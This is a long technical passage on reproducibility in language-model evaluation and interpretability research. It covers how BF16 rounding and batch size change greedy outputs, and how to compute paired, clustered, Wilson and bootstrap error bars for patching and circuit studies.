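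Rounding errors change the text when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a model choosing between "know" and "have" in BF16. In one run, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same prompt, it gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked "have" and the two texts diverged from there. These probabilities imply a logit difference of 0.125 in the first run and almost exactly zero in the second, a change that looks like a single BF16 step.

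### Run-to-run determinism and batch invariance

A common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once, and the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Horace He quotes Yuan and colleagues as an example of this view and argues that it is mostly wrong for language models. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. The forward pass, which computes the logits from the prompt, normally contains no operation in which the order of addition depends on the cores' timing.

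A forward pass usually has run-to-run determinism, meaning that the same program gives the same bits if it processes the same batch of prompts on the same machine. But it usually lacks batch invariance, so a prompt's logits can depend on whether the GPU processes it alone or with 31 others.

When a GPU multiplies matrices for a large batch, each core can calculate its own part of the output from start to finish. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so to save time the software splits each long sum among several cores and adds the partial sums at the end, which changes the order of addition. The same happens in normalisation, the step that rescales a token's activations by their overall size. In attention, the model also adds up information from earlier tokens, so the order can depend on how the software divides the text as well as on the number of prompts.

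On a company's server, the batch depends on how many other people are using the model at that moment. The server may be deterministic given all the requests it receives, but each user sees only their own requests, so changes in the output look random to them.

A researcher running a script on their own GPU can repeat a result much more easily. If the script always groups the prompts the same way, a second run on the same machine should match the first exactly, so it is quite plausible that *AttnDiff* found no standard deviation. But identical reruns show only run-to-run determinism. Another team whose GPU has less memory may have to halve the batch size, and could then get slightly different numbers from the same code.

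Even on a private machine, batches may vary without the researcher noticing, because popular inference programs such as vLLM assemble them automatically. Some interpretability methods score components using gradients, which are computed by running the model backwards, and these scores could also differ between two otherwise identical runs. A widely used attention routine lets cores add up gradients in whatever order they finish, because fixing the order would make it much slower.

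A quick check can easily miss differences between runs. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of language models using tools in Polish, began by loading the model twice and running one task at temperature zero after each load. The outputs were identical. In the main experiment, 180 pairs of runs had identical prompts and settings, but only 100 gave the same raw output. Of the other 80, 43 differed from the first step. The paper doesn't identify the cause and concludes only that the output depends on more than the prompt.

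### A thousand answers and 12 hardware settings

He tested how much batching matters by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. The next words gave Feynman's birthplace, as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. Both are correct, so a factual test that stopped there would have scored every answer the same. Later near ties between candidate tokens split the answers further.

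He then replaced the standard routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the differences, since the model, the prompt and the decoding method stayed the same.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much accuracy changes when the hardware changes too. They ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics and programming tests, using every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32, for 12 settings in all. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The table gives the results for one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with greedy decoding.

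| Format | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | MATH500 problems with differing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 99.6% |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 86.0% |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 points | 5.8% |

Yuan and colleagues summarise the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. The figure is a standard deviation over 12 settings, so the best and worst settings must have differed by at least 17 percentage points in accuracy. Someone comparing two models could easily mistake a gap that large for a real improvement.

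But it is also the most extreme case, because it combines long answers with a short test. AIME'24 has 30 questions, so a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, nearly every BF16 output differed somewhere, but accuracy barely moved. The two models that don't reason at length had standard deviations below 2 points even on AIME'24.

FP32 greatly reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Yuan and colleagues report in their main text that 2.2% of MATH500 outputs diverged in FP32, but the table in their appendix lists 5.8%. On the hardest programming test, 24% of outputs diverged, although the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.42 points.

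The results are also evidence against using greedy decoding to get a stable score. When Yuan and colleagues instead averaged the scores of 16 randomly sampled answers per AIME'24 question, the BF16 standard deviation between settings fell to 1.7 points, and with 64 answers it fell to 0.4. Those figures cover six settings rather than 12, so the comparison is rough. But greedy decoding produces only one answer per question, so any change caused by rounding isn't averaged out.

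They therefore recommend that researchers with enough resources sample several answers and report the mean with error bars, and that those who use a single greedy run use FP32.

### How often a near tie flips

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the two quantities that decide whether a token changes. One is the gap $g$ between the two highest logits. The other is the shift $\Delta$ in that gap when the same model runs on a different type of GPU. The token changes only if the shift is larger than the gap and goes in the right direction, which it does about half the time. This gives the probability $p$ of a change at one token, and the probability $D$ that an answer of $L$ tokens changes somewhere:

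$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big[P(g < |\Delta|)\big], \qquad D = 1 - (1 - p)^L$$

In BF16, the median shift was 0.063. The models were usually confident, but about 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, and for small gaps the share of tokens was roughly proportional to the size of the gap. With that shift and a share of 0.1 per unit of gap, the chance $p$ that a given token changes is about 0.3%. At that rate, 47% of 200-token answers and 96% of 1,000-token answers would change somewhere. With computation in FP32, the shift between two of the GPU types was about 0.00002, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1,000-token answers would change.

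The formula is only approximate. Across 18 combinations of model, test and method, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. But the formula explains why the problem doesn't suddenly stop at some level of precision, since ten times more precision gives about a tenth as many flips.

In end-to-end tests with ordinary BF16, Cooper and colleagues found that at least two of three GPU types produced different text for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test. Even on a single GPU, up to 25% of comparisons between runs with different seeds showed a difference. The seed should have no effect under greedy decoding, and Cooper and colleagues attribute these differences entirely to how vLLM had grouped the prompts.

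### What it costs to fix the order

Horace He's batch-invariant routines made inference slower. Generating 1,000 short answers with an eight-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with a better attention routine. That slowdown would be expensive for a company serving millions of people, but most researchers can probably accept it. The routines don't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU.

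Yuan and colleagues designed LayerCast to keep rounding errors small wherever the model runs. It stores most weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. This uses 34% less memory than running everything in FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged. The GPU maker's software still determines the order of addition, so the logits continue to differ slightly between machines.

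ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues released in September 2026, fixes the order of addition as well. It chooses how to split each sum from the matrix dimensions alone, adds the partial sums in a set sequence, and avoids the specialised multiplication units whose rounding differs between GPU generations. In tests across three types of GPU, results with LayerCast still differed in five of 12 combinations of model and test, affecting up to 0.51% of problems. With ReproFuse, only one problem in one combination differed, and its final answer was the same.

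ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It doesn't cover attention or normalisation, and Cooper and colleagues traced the one remaining difference to the attention routine on one GPU type. They ran every experiment on one GPU at a time, so they didn't test models too big for a single GPU.

Cooper and colleagues describe another approach, LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues, 2026), which generates text quickly with ordinary routines and periodically recomputes it in a fixed way. If the two versions differ, the system goes back and continues from the recomputed one. It does this extra work only for requests that need determinism, which suits a shared server, but the guarantee holds only between GPUs of the same type.

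### What rounding does to interpretability results

Much of this evidence concerns long generated answers. A typical patching study reads the logits after one forward pass and generates no text, so a small difference cannot grow over a series of generated tokens.

The shift in a logit difference should therefore be small. Cooper and colleagues' median of 0.063 in BF16 would be less than 2% of the IOI study's average of 3.56. If the shifts on different prompts are independent, they partly cancel, and the average over 100 prompts would typically move by about 0.01, compared with a standard error of 0.2 in the hypothetical 100-prompt study. In FP32, the shift would be visible only if you printed five or six decimal places. Researchers who call an average logit difference deterministic are close to right in practice.

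Results from single prompts are less reliable. Suppose overwriting an attention head changes the logit difference on one prompt by 0.03. If the program stores its logits in BF16 and they lie between 16 and 32, the measured change will be either zero or 0.125. Averaging over many prompts can recover the effect, but that doesn't help a researcher who presents one striking example.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how rounding affects probes. The 768 probes used activations from three open models to recognise the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam messages. Khatri trained each probe on activations computed in batches of four, then tested it on the same test texts with activations from other batch sizes and formats.

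When the probes were run on activations from the end of the prompt, their accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual classifications changed. In FP32, with only the batch size varying, none of 201,960 classifications changed.

Results were less stable once the models began to generate text. Changing the batch size in BF16 altered the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and by the 20th token the two runs had different tokens for 25% of them. The probes' classifications changed in at most 0.15% of cases where the tokens still matched, but in 12.9% of cases where the texts had diverged. Rounding alone therefore had little effect on the classifications, which changed mainly because the generated text was different. This casts doubt on *Fusion Steering*'s guarantee of one reproducible output, and is a problem for any study that scores what a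 model writes after an intervention.

Khatri also found that two to nine times as many classifications changed as the change in accuracy suggested, because changes from right to wrong partly cancelled out changes from wrong to right. Khatri used PyTorch's deterministic mode throughout, which ensures that identical batches give identical results but doesn't make the results independent of batch size.

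Sometimes the format fails altogether, which is at least easy to notice. One of the models, Gemma-3-4B, produced activations too large for FP16, which can't store numbers above 65,504. Most of the stored values were not valid numbers, and Khatri had to discard every result for that model in FP16.

Khatri tested probes, not patching scores or circuits. A circuit is more sensitive to small numerical changes because a threshold turns a continuous score into a yes or no, much as greedy decoding does. Suppose 1,000 connections have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the search keeps those above 0.05. If each score moves by 0.01 in a random direction, which is roughly the BF16 estimate for 100 prompts, 200 connections are close enough to the threshold to cross it, and about 100 will. Half of those leave the circuit and half enter it, so the old and new circuits have a Jaccard index of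 about 0.82. If each score moves by only 0.00001, the chance that any connection crosses the threshold is about one in ten.

The example treats each connection separately, but the program by Conmy and colleagues removes connections one after another. One different decision therefore changes the network in which the program tests all the later connections. That change could alter later decisions or make no further difference.

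Circuits for individual prompts may be even more sensitive, because the errors can't cancel out in an average over prompts. Franco and colleagues trace such circuits by removing signals until an attention weight falls below a threshold. They used CPUs for GPT-2 small and GPUs for the larger Gemma-2 2B. Someone repeating the work on different hardware may not find every borderline signal again.

Researchers can measure this for their own circuit by running the search again with a different batch size and counting the components that change. They can also avoid most of the problem by using FP32, which takes little memory for the small models common in this field. The weights of GPT-2 small take up only about half a gigabyte in FP32.

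### What to report

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), an interpretability study of why a model treats 9.11 as larger than 9.8, shows that numerical settings can be reported in a few lines. It lists FP16 for the weights and FP32 for the interventions, a batch size of 1, an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the versions of Python, CUDA (Nvidia's GPU software) and the main libraries. It also prints the exact prompt templates.

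A batch size of 1 is a good choice for a small study because no other prompts in the batch can affect the result. But it is slow, and a different GPU may still add numbers in a different order.

An inference-only study should report:

- the precision of the weights, the computation and any values the researchers overwrite
- the batch size, and whether the software chose the batches itself
- the type of GPU and how many ran the model together
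- the versions of the libraries and GPU software, and the attention routine
- the exact revision of the model
- the full text that reached the model, including anything a template added
- for a hosted model, the version and the dates of the runs.

Cooper and colleagues point out that recent Nvidia GPUs often carry out FP32 multiplication in a faster mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs to 10 binary digits, the same as FP16. Authors who report using FP32 should say whether they turned TF32 off.

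The full text of the prompt matters because a template can change it unnoticed. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the prompt, so when Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, runs that were meant to be identical received different prompts. This produced apparent differences between GPUs in up to 37.6% of cases where there would otherwise have been none. The researchers fixed the date for all their reported experiments.

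Researchers using a hosted model usually can't choose the batch size or the hardware, and may not be able to find out what they were. They can send each prompt several times on different days, report how often the answer changed, and publish the raw outputs so that others can still repeat the analysis after the company retires the model.

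## How to estimate error when the run itself does not vary

*WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate buttons and menus on a screen, tested repeatability by running one model three times with greedy decoding on different GPUs. The model got exactly 278 of 510 test items right each time. The study concluded that all the variance in its numbers came from training rather than evaluation.

The model scored 54.5% on those 510 items in all three runs, so an error bar based on the variation between runs would have zero width. The score could still differ on 510 other items of the same kind. If the items are independent, the standard error is √(0.545 × 0.455/510), or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 50% to 59%.

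Changing the random seed between runs doesn't help, because the seed has no effect at temperature zero (*There Is No Neutral Harness*, 2026). *Projected Distillation* (2026) warns that the resulting standard deviation of zero does not measure how precisely the mean is estimated.

Numerical nondeterminism can make the error bar slightly wider than zero, but the error bar still leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test items. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process images, three greedy runs with different seeds gave standard deviations below 0.5 points. The paper advises against using these to compare models, because every run used the same items and the choice of items is the main source of uncertainty.

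Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and each gives the same answers on every run. If A can answer half of all possible questions, its score on 100 randomly chosen ones has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 questions. B's lead of two could easily be due to the choice of questions.

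### When the prompts are the whole population

Canesse and colleagues call their scores exact and compare them to accuracy on a fixed benchmark. There is a respectable statistical argument for this. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, points out that anyone who repeats an evaluation on a published benchmark will use the same problems, so differences between the problems are not sampling noise. In Ye's extreme case, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 50% every time. With greedy decoding, every right-or-wrong test gives the same score each time, apart from numerical nondeterminism.

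Survey statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. If researchers draw $n$ prompts at random, without replacement, from a population of $N$, the standard error is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{N}}$$

Testing 200 of 500 possible prompts reduces the standard error to 0.77 times its usual value. Testing all 500 reduces it to zero because, as *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) explains, no randomness is left.

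Some interpretability studies can test the whole population. There are only 100 prompts of the form "3 + 4 =" with single-digit numbers, so a team studying how a model completes them can run them all. The average result has no sampling error as long as the team's claim is about those 100 prompts.

The same data can also support two different error estimates. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3. For $N$ problems and $R$ runs of each, they write the variance of a score as

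$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the chance of success differs between problems, and $\mu_w$ measures how much results vary between runs on the same problem. Both terms matter for a claim about new problems, but only the second matters for a claim about those 99 problems. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for those 99.

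As the temperature approaches zero, so does $\mu_w$. A study that uses greedy decoding therefore has an error of zero for its own prompts and $\sigma_b/\sqrt{N}$ for new ones.

The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

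Most interpretability claims need the second kind of estimate. Sida Wang thinks a fixed set is the right target only when those particular questions matter, as in a driving theory test with published questions. A few hundred sentences about Mary and John are of interest mainly as examples of how GPT-2 small handles such sentences. Canesse and colleagues can fairly call their scores exact for the 50 failures they tested, but anyone choosing a method will want to know how it would do on other failures.

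The population can include interventions as well as prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching result as an average over many tests, each with a pair of prompts and a set of components to restore. The choice of heads adds sampling error if researchers pick them at random and make a claim about heads in general, but not if they always patch the same head.

A better objection to treating the prompts as a sample from the wider population is that researchers rarely draw them at random. Zhou and colleagues took the newest problems on a website and admit that treating them as a random sample is an idealisation. In the IOI study, the researchers drew the names at random but wrote the 15 templates themselves. The standard error is therefore only a rough guide to how the result would change with someone else's templates.

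### Miller's formulas

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller of Anthropic, sets out formulas for prompts that stand for a wider set. Miller splits the score on prompt $i$ into two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

The first part, $x_i$, is the average score the model would get if it answered that prompt endlessly. The second, $\epsilon_i$, is the luck of a single answer, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. For $n$ independent prompts, the variance of the average score is

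$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

With greedy decoding, $\epsilon_i$ is zero, so the second term vanishes, leaving only $\text{Var}(x)$. Some of Miller's advice no longer applies, such as sampling $K$ answers per prompt to reduce the second term to $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K$. Miller also suggests scoring a model by the probability it gives to the right answer, which removes the term. A patching study that measures logit differences does something similar, since it never samples an answer.

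Miller advises against switching to greedy decoding just to remove sampling noise. In a true-or-false test where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the sampling term is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Greedy decoding always picks the likelier answer, which turns every $x_i$ into 0 or 1 and raises $\text{Var}(x)$ to 1/4. The total is the same as with one sampled answer per question, but resampling can no longer reduce it. Scoring each question by the model's probability of answering correctly would remove the sampling term and leave only 1/12.

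Greedy decoding can also change the average score. If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1, the average score is 2/3 with sampled answers and 3/4 with greedy ones. None of this matters if the researchers want to know how the model behaves at temperature zero.

The rest of the framework applies unchanged to greedy runs. The standard error of a single average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For right-or-wrong scores, this is almost exactly $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$.

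To compare two models, or one model before and after an intervention, researchers should subtract the scores prompt by prompt. With $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$, the paired standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}}, \qquad \text{Var}(d) = \text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

If both versions tend to fail on the same prompts, the covariance between their scores is positive and the standard error of the difference shrinks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the scores of leading models on popular tests.

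Prompts often come in groups, or clusters, such as questions about the same passage or sentences from the same template. Writing $d_{i,c}$ for the difference on prompt $i$ in cluster $c$, the clustered version is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \sum_i \sum_j (d_{i,c} - \bar{d})(d_{j,c} - \bar{d})}$$

To calculate the clustered standard error, you add up the deviations from the average within each cluster, square each total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by $n$. The totals are large when the deviations within a cluster mostly have the same sign. In Miller's measurements for single models, clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

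The last formula gives the number of independent prompts needed to detect a difference $\delta$. Under greedy decoding, it reduces to

$$n = \omega^2\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the paired differences in $x$. For studies that sample answers, Miller adds each model's sampling variance, divided by the number of answers per prompt, to $\omega^2$. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power), the two $z$ values add to 2.8. In Miller's example, where $\omega^2 = 1/9$, detecting a difference of three points requires 969 questions.

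### One result with three standard errors

Suppose a model answers 200 prompts with greedy decoding and gets 150 right. The researchers remove one component and run the same prompts again. This time, 22 right answers become wrong and 6 wrong answers become right, so the model gets 134 right. Accuracy falls 8 points, from 75% to 67%.

A reader who sees only the two percentages might treat them as independent samples:

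$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200} + \frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{200}} = 0.045$$

That is 4.5 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from −17 to +1, so it includes zero.

But both scores come from the same prompts. The difference is −1 on 22 prompts, +1 on 6 and zero on the other 172. These values have a variance of 0.134, so the paired standard error is √(0.134/200), or 2.6 points. The interval is about −13 to −3, which excludes zero, so the component now appears to matter.

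Paired comparison of methods on the same test examples gains a lot for very little work, and some researchers may be missing it. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) uses greedy decoding and, sensibly, estimates uncertainty by resampling the test examples. The intervals were about ±6 points on tests with 229 and 254 examples, and the paper concluded that it couldn't claim significant differences between methods. It seems to have calculated a separate interval for each method, in which case a paired comparison might have given a clearer answer.

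Now suppose the 200 prompts come from 10 templates, with 20 prompts each, and the differences have a correlation of 0.2 within a template. If removing the component breaks one sentence about Mary and John, it is more likely to break the same sentence about Alice and Bob. With $m$ prompts per template and a within-template correlation of $\rho$, the variance is multiplied by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$$

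Multiplying the standard error by √4.8 raises it to 5.7 points, and the interval again includes zero. The 200 prompts provide only about as much information as 42 independent ones.

| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent samples | 4.5 points | −17 to +1 |
| Paired prompts | 2.6 points | −13 to −3 |
| Paired prompts, clustered by template | 5.7 points | −19 to +3 |

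Even the last interval is too narrow, because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many versions of each template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, one model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions of each. Intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time, instead of 95%. Redrawing whole templates with the bootstrap raised this to only 85%.

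A simple improvement is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26, the value from a t-distribution for ten clusters. This widens the interval in the example to about −21 to +5. Qiu mentions more elaborate corrections but prefers to estimate the correlation from earlier data on other templates. Widening the ordinary intervals this way restored coverage to between 93% and 98%.

An exact test does not assume a normal distribution. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, averages the results within each group and then applies a sign-flip test. If the component has no effect, each template's average change could just as well have had the opposite sign. The researcher tries every combination of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations that give an overall change at least as large as the real one. With four templates that show a change, the smallest possible p-value is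 0.125, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. Reaching it takes at least six such templates, and with ten the minimum is 0.002.

Writing more templates from the start is better. With 200 independent prompts, the example study would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, but with ten templates the change would have to be about 16 points for the same chance. If the study spread the same 200 prompts over 100 templates, two per template, and the correlation stayed the same, the variance multiplier would be 1.2 instead of 4.8. The standard error would then be 2.8 points, and an 8-point fall would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

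Clustering also affects the standard error for the IOI study. With an invented standard deviation of 2, its 100,000 prompts gave a standard error of about 0.006 for new sentences from the same 15 templates. If the within-template correlation were 0.2, the standard error for sentences from new templates would be about 0.23, nearly 40 times larger, and adding more names and places to the same templates would hardly reduce it.

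A small study can still cover many templates. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) used only 24 new prompts to retest a result about two groups of heads in the IOI circuit, but these prompts covered eight templates. The result met criteria set in advance on all eight templates, which is more informative than one average over hundreds of sentences from a single template.

These calculations need the score on every prompt, which is a good reason to publish those scores along with the averages. *evalci* computes confidence intervals and significance tests from a table of per-prompt scores, without a GPU.

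### When there are too few prompts for the normal distribution

Miller's intervals depend on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent values roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests are too small for this. They simulated tests with a known true accuracy and counted how often each type of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

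The formula fails when a model gets every question right. For 20 right answers out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Greedy decoding does not cause this. The bootstrap has the same problem, because redrawing from 20 right answers always gives 20 right answers. *Fixed or Deleted?* reports some intervals that collapsed this way and says they reflect the sample, not certainty about new cases.

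For right-or-wrong scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that are easy to compute:

- **The Wilson interval** contains every true accuracy that is compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each candidate accuracy would imply. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.
- **A Bayesian interval** starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 20 out of 20, it also starts at 84%.

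The Wilson interval also avoids the impossible upper limit in the earlier example of 99 right answers out of 100. It runs from about 95% to 99.8%, while the usual two-sigma bar ran from 97% to 101%.

The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones.

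Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests, since Miller also requires a large number of questions. In the worked example, the normal approximation would be fine if the 200 prompts were independent. Of the 28 answers that changed, 22 changed for the worse, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about four times in 1,000. The difficulty is that the prompts come from ten templates, so they are not independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were also too small in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage.

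Their simulations used only right-or-wrong results and measures computed from them, so they don't directly show how well the intervals work for logit differences. A t-distribution interval is a reasonable default for an average logit difference over a few dozen independent prompts, unless a few extreme prompts dominate the average.

### Quantities that are not averages

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, because the formula is simpler and gives nearly the same answer. In interpretability, a better use for it is the share of an effect that patching restores. If the average logit difference is 4 on clean prompts, 0 on corrupted prompts and 3 after patching, patching has restored

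$$\frac{3 - 0}{4 - 0} = 75\%$$

All three averages vary with the choice of prompts, and they vary together. To bootstrap the 75%, the researchers redraw the prompt pairs with replacement, keeping each pair's three measurements together, and recalculate the averages and the ratio. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the ratios is the 95% interval. If the prompts come from templates, the researchers should redraw whole templates instead of individual pairs.

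*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) follows this procedure, using the same redrawn clusters for the clean, ablated and patched runs. It reports no interval over prompts for a condition with only one distinct pair, because repeating a deterministic run doesn't add independent prompts. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches several token positions in each prompt but redraws whole prompts, which is sensible because positions in the same prompt are not independent.

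The bootstrap doesn't make up for having few prompts. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on the F1 score, a nonlinear measure of classification accuracy, and its intervals were too narrow in small samples even with 10,000 redraws. They recommend a Bayesian method for this case too, but it requires a probability model of the data. No such model is readily available for a complete circuit search, so the bootstrap remains the practical choice. A ratio that divides by the difference between the clean and corrupted averages also becomes unstable when that difference is small, because some redraws will divide by nearly zero.

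### Answering question 7

Two checklists show how to label different kinds of variation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), an activation-patching study, answers Yes on its checklist and explains that its error bars are one standard deviation across input pairs. The label is clear, although a standard error would have been more useful for judging the average effect. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) distinguishes standard deviations across training seeds from bootstrap intervals over test problems.

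According to the guidelines, authors who put error bars in a table or plot should explain in the text how they calculated them and refer to the table or plot. For the worked example, the text could report that accuracy fell by 8 points, with a standard error of 5.7 points and a 95% interval from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 5. It should also give the number of templates next to the number of prompts, as Miller recommends for any clustered test.

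The authors should answer Yes even though the interval includes zero, because question 7 asks whether they report uncertainty, not whether the effect is significant. If they had repeated the run with a different batch size and got the same answers, they could write:

> Yes. Section 4 and Table 2 report each change in accuracy with its standard error and 95% confidence interval. We calculated these from paired differences clustered by template, using a t-distribution and assuming the 10 templates are independent. The error bars reflect variation from the choice of templates and prompts. They do not include variation between runs, because we used greedy decoding and a second run with a different batch size gave identical answers.

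## Whether circuits stay the same when the prompts are resampled

A standard error estimates how much an average would vary with other prompts. Many interpretability studies report a circuit, which is a list of connections, so the formulas for averages don't apply. Researchers can draw new prompts, repeat the search and check how many of the connections the search finds again. Méloux and colleagues did this for three tasks and three models. They argue that researchers should treat a published circuit as a statistical estimate that might change with another sample of prompts.

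### How small errors in the scores change the circuit

The score $S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})$ is the effect of patching one component $e$ on one pair of prompts. Here the components are edges, the connections between attention heads and other parts of the model. Researchers want to know the average effect over the whole population $P$ of prompt pairs:

$$S(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x_{\text{corr}}) \sim P}\big[S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})\big]$$

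With only $n$ pairs, they can estimate it:

$$\hat{S}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x_{i,\text{corr}})$$

A selection rule $A$ then turns the estimated scores of all the edges into a circuit, $\hat{C} = A(\{\hat{S}(e)\})$.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and patching them one at a time is slow. Méloux and colleagues therefore studied a fast approximation called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in several steps and measures at each step how steeply the output changes with each edge's activation. An edge's score is its average slope times the total change in its activation.

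They also measured exact effects in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was about half its mean. With the fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Some of this variation is real, since an edge can matter more in some sentences than in others, but the approximation adds more.

These scores are still fairly precise once averaged. Over 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. But even small errors can change which edges are selected. Suppose two edges have true scores of 0.50 and 0.48, and the circuit has room for one of them. If their errors are independent, the weaker edge will score higher and replace the stronger one in about 28% of samples of 100 prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, that rises to 39%.

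The selection rule in this study can magnify the change. It starts with the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores and adds more until some of them form a path from the input to the output. It also drops edges that lead nowhere. One missing edge can therefore remove a whole branch or cause the program to add other edges.

### One hundred redrawn datasets

Méloux and colleagues used three tasks. The first was IOI, the second was completing a year with a later one, and the third was subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb after a phrase such as "The worker". They ran all three on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer model from Meta with about a billion parameters), and the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta tuned to follow instructions.

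They varied the prompts by drawing 100 bootstrap datasets, generating new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrasing. For each circuit they also measured the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

If two circuits of equal size share a fraction $s$ of their edges, their Jaccard index is $J = s/(2-s)$, so $s = 2J/(1+J)$. The table uses this formula to convert the average Jaccard indices to shared fractions.

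| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Edges in common, for equal sizes | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
| Newly generated data | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
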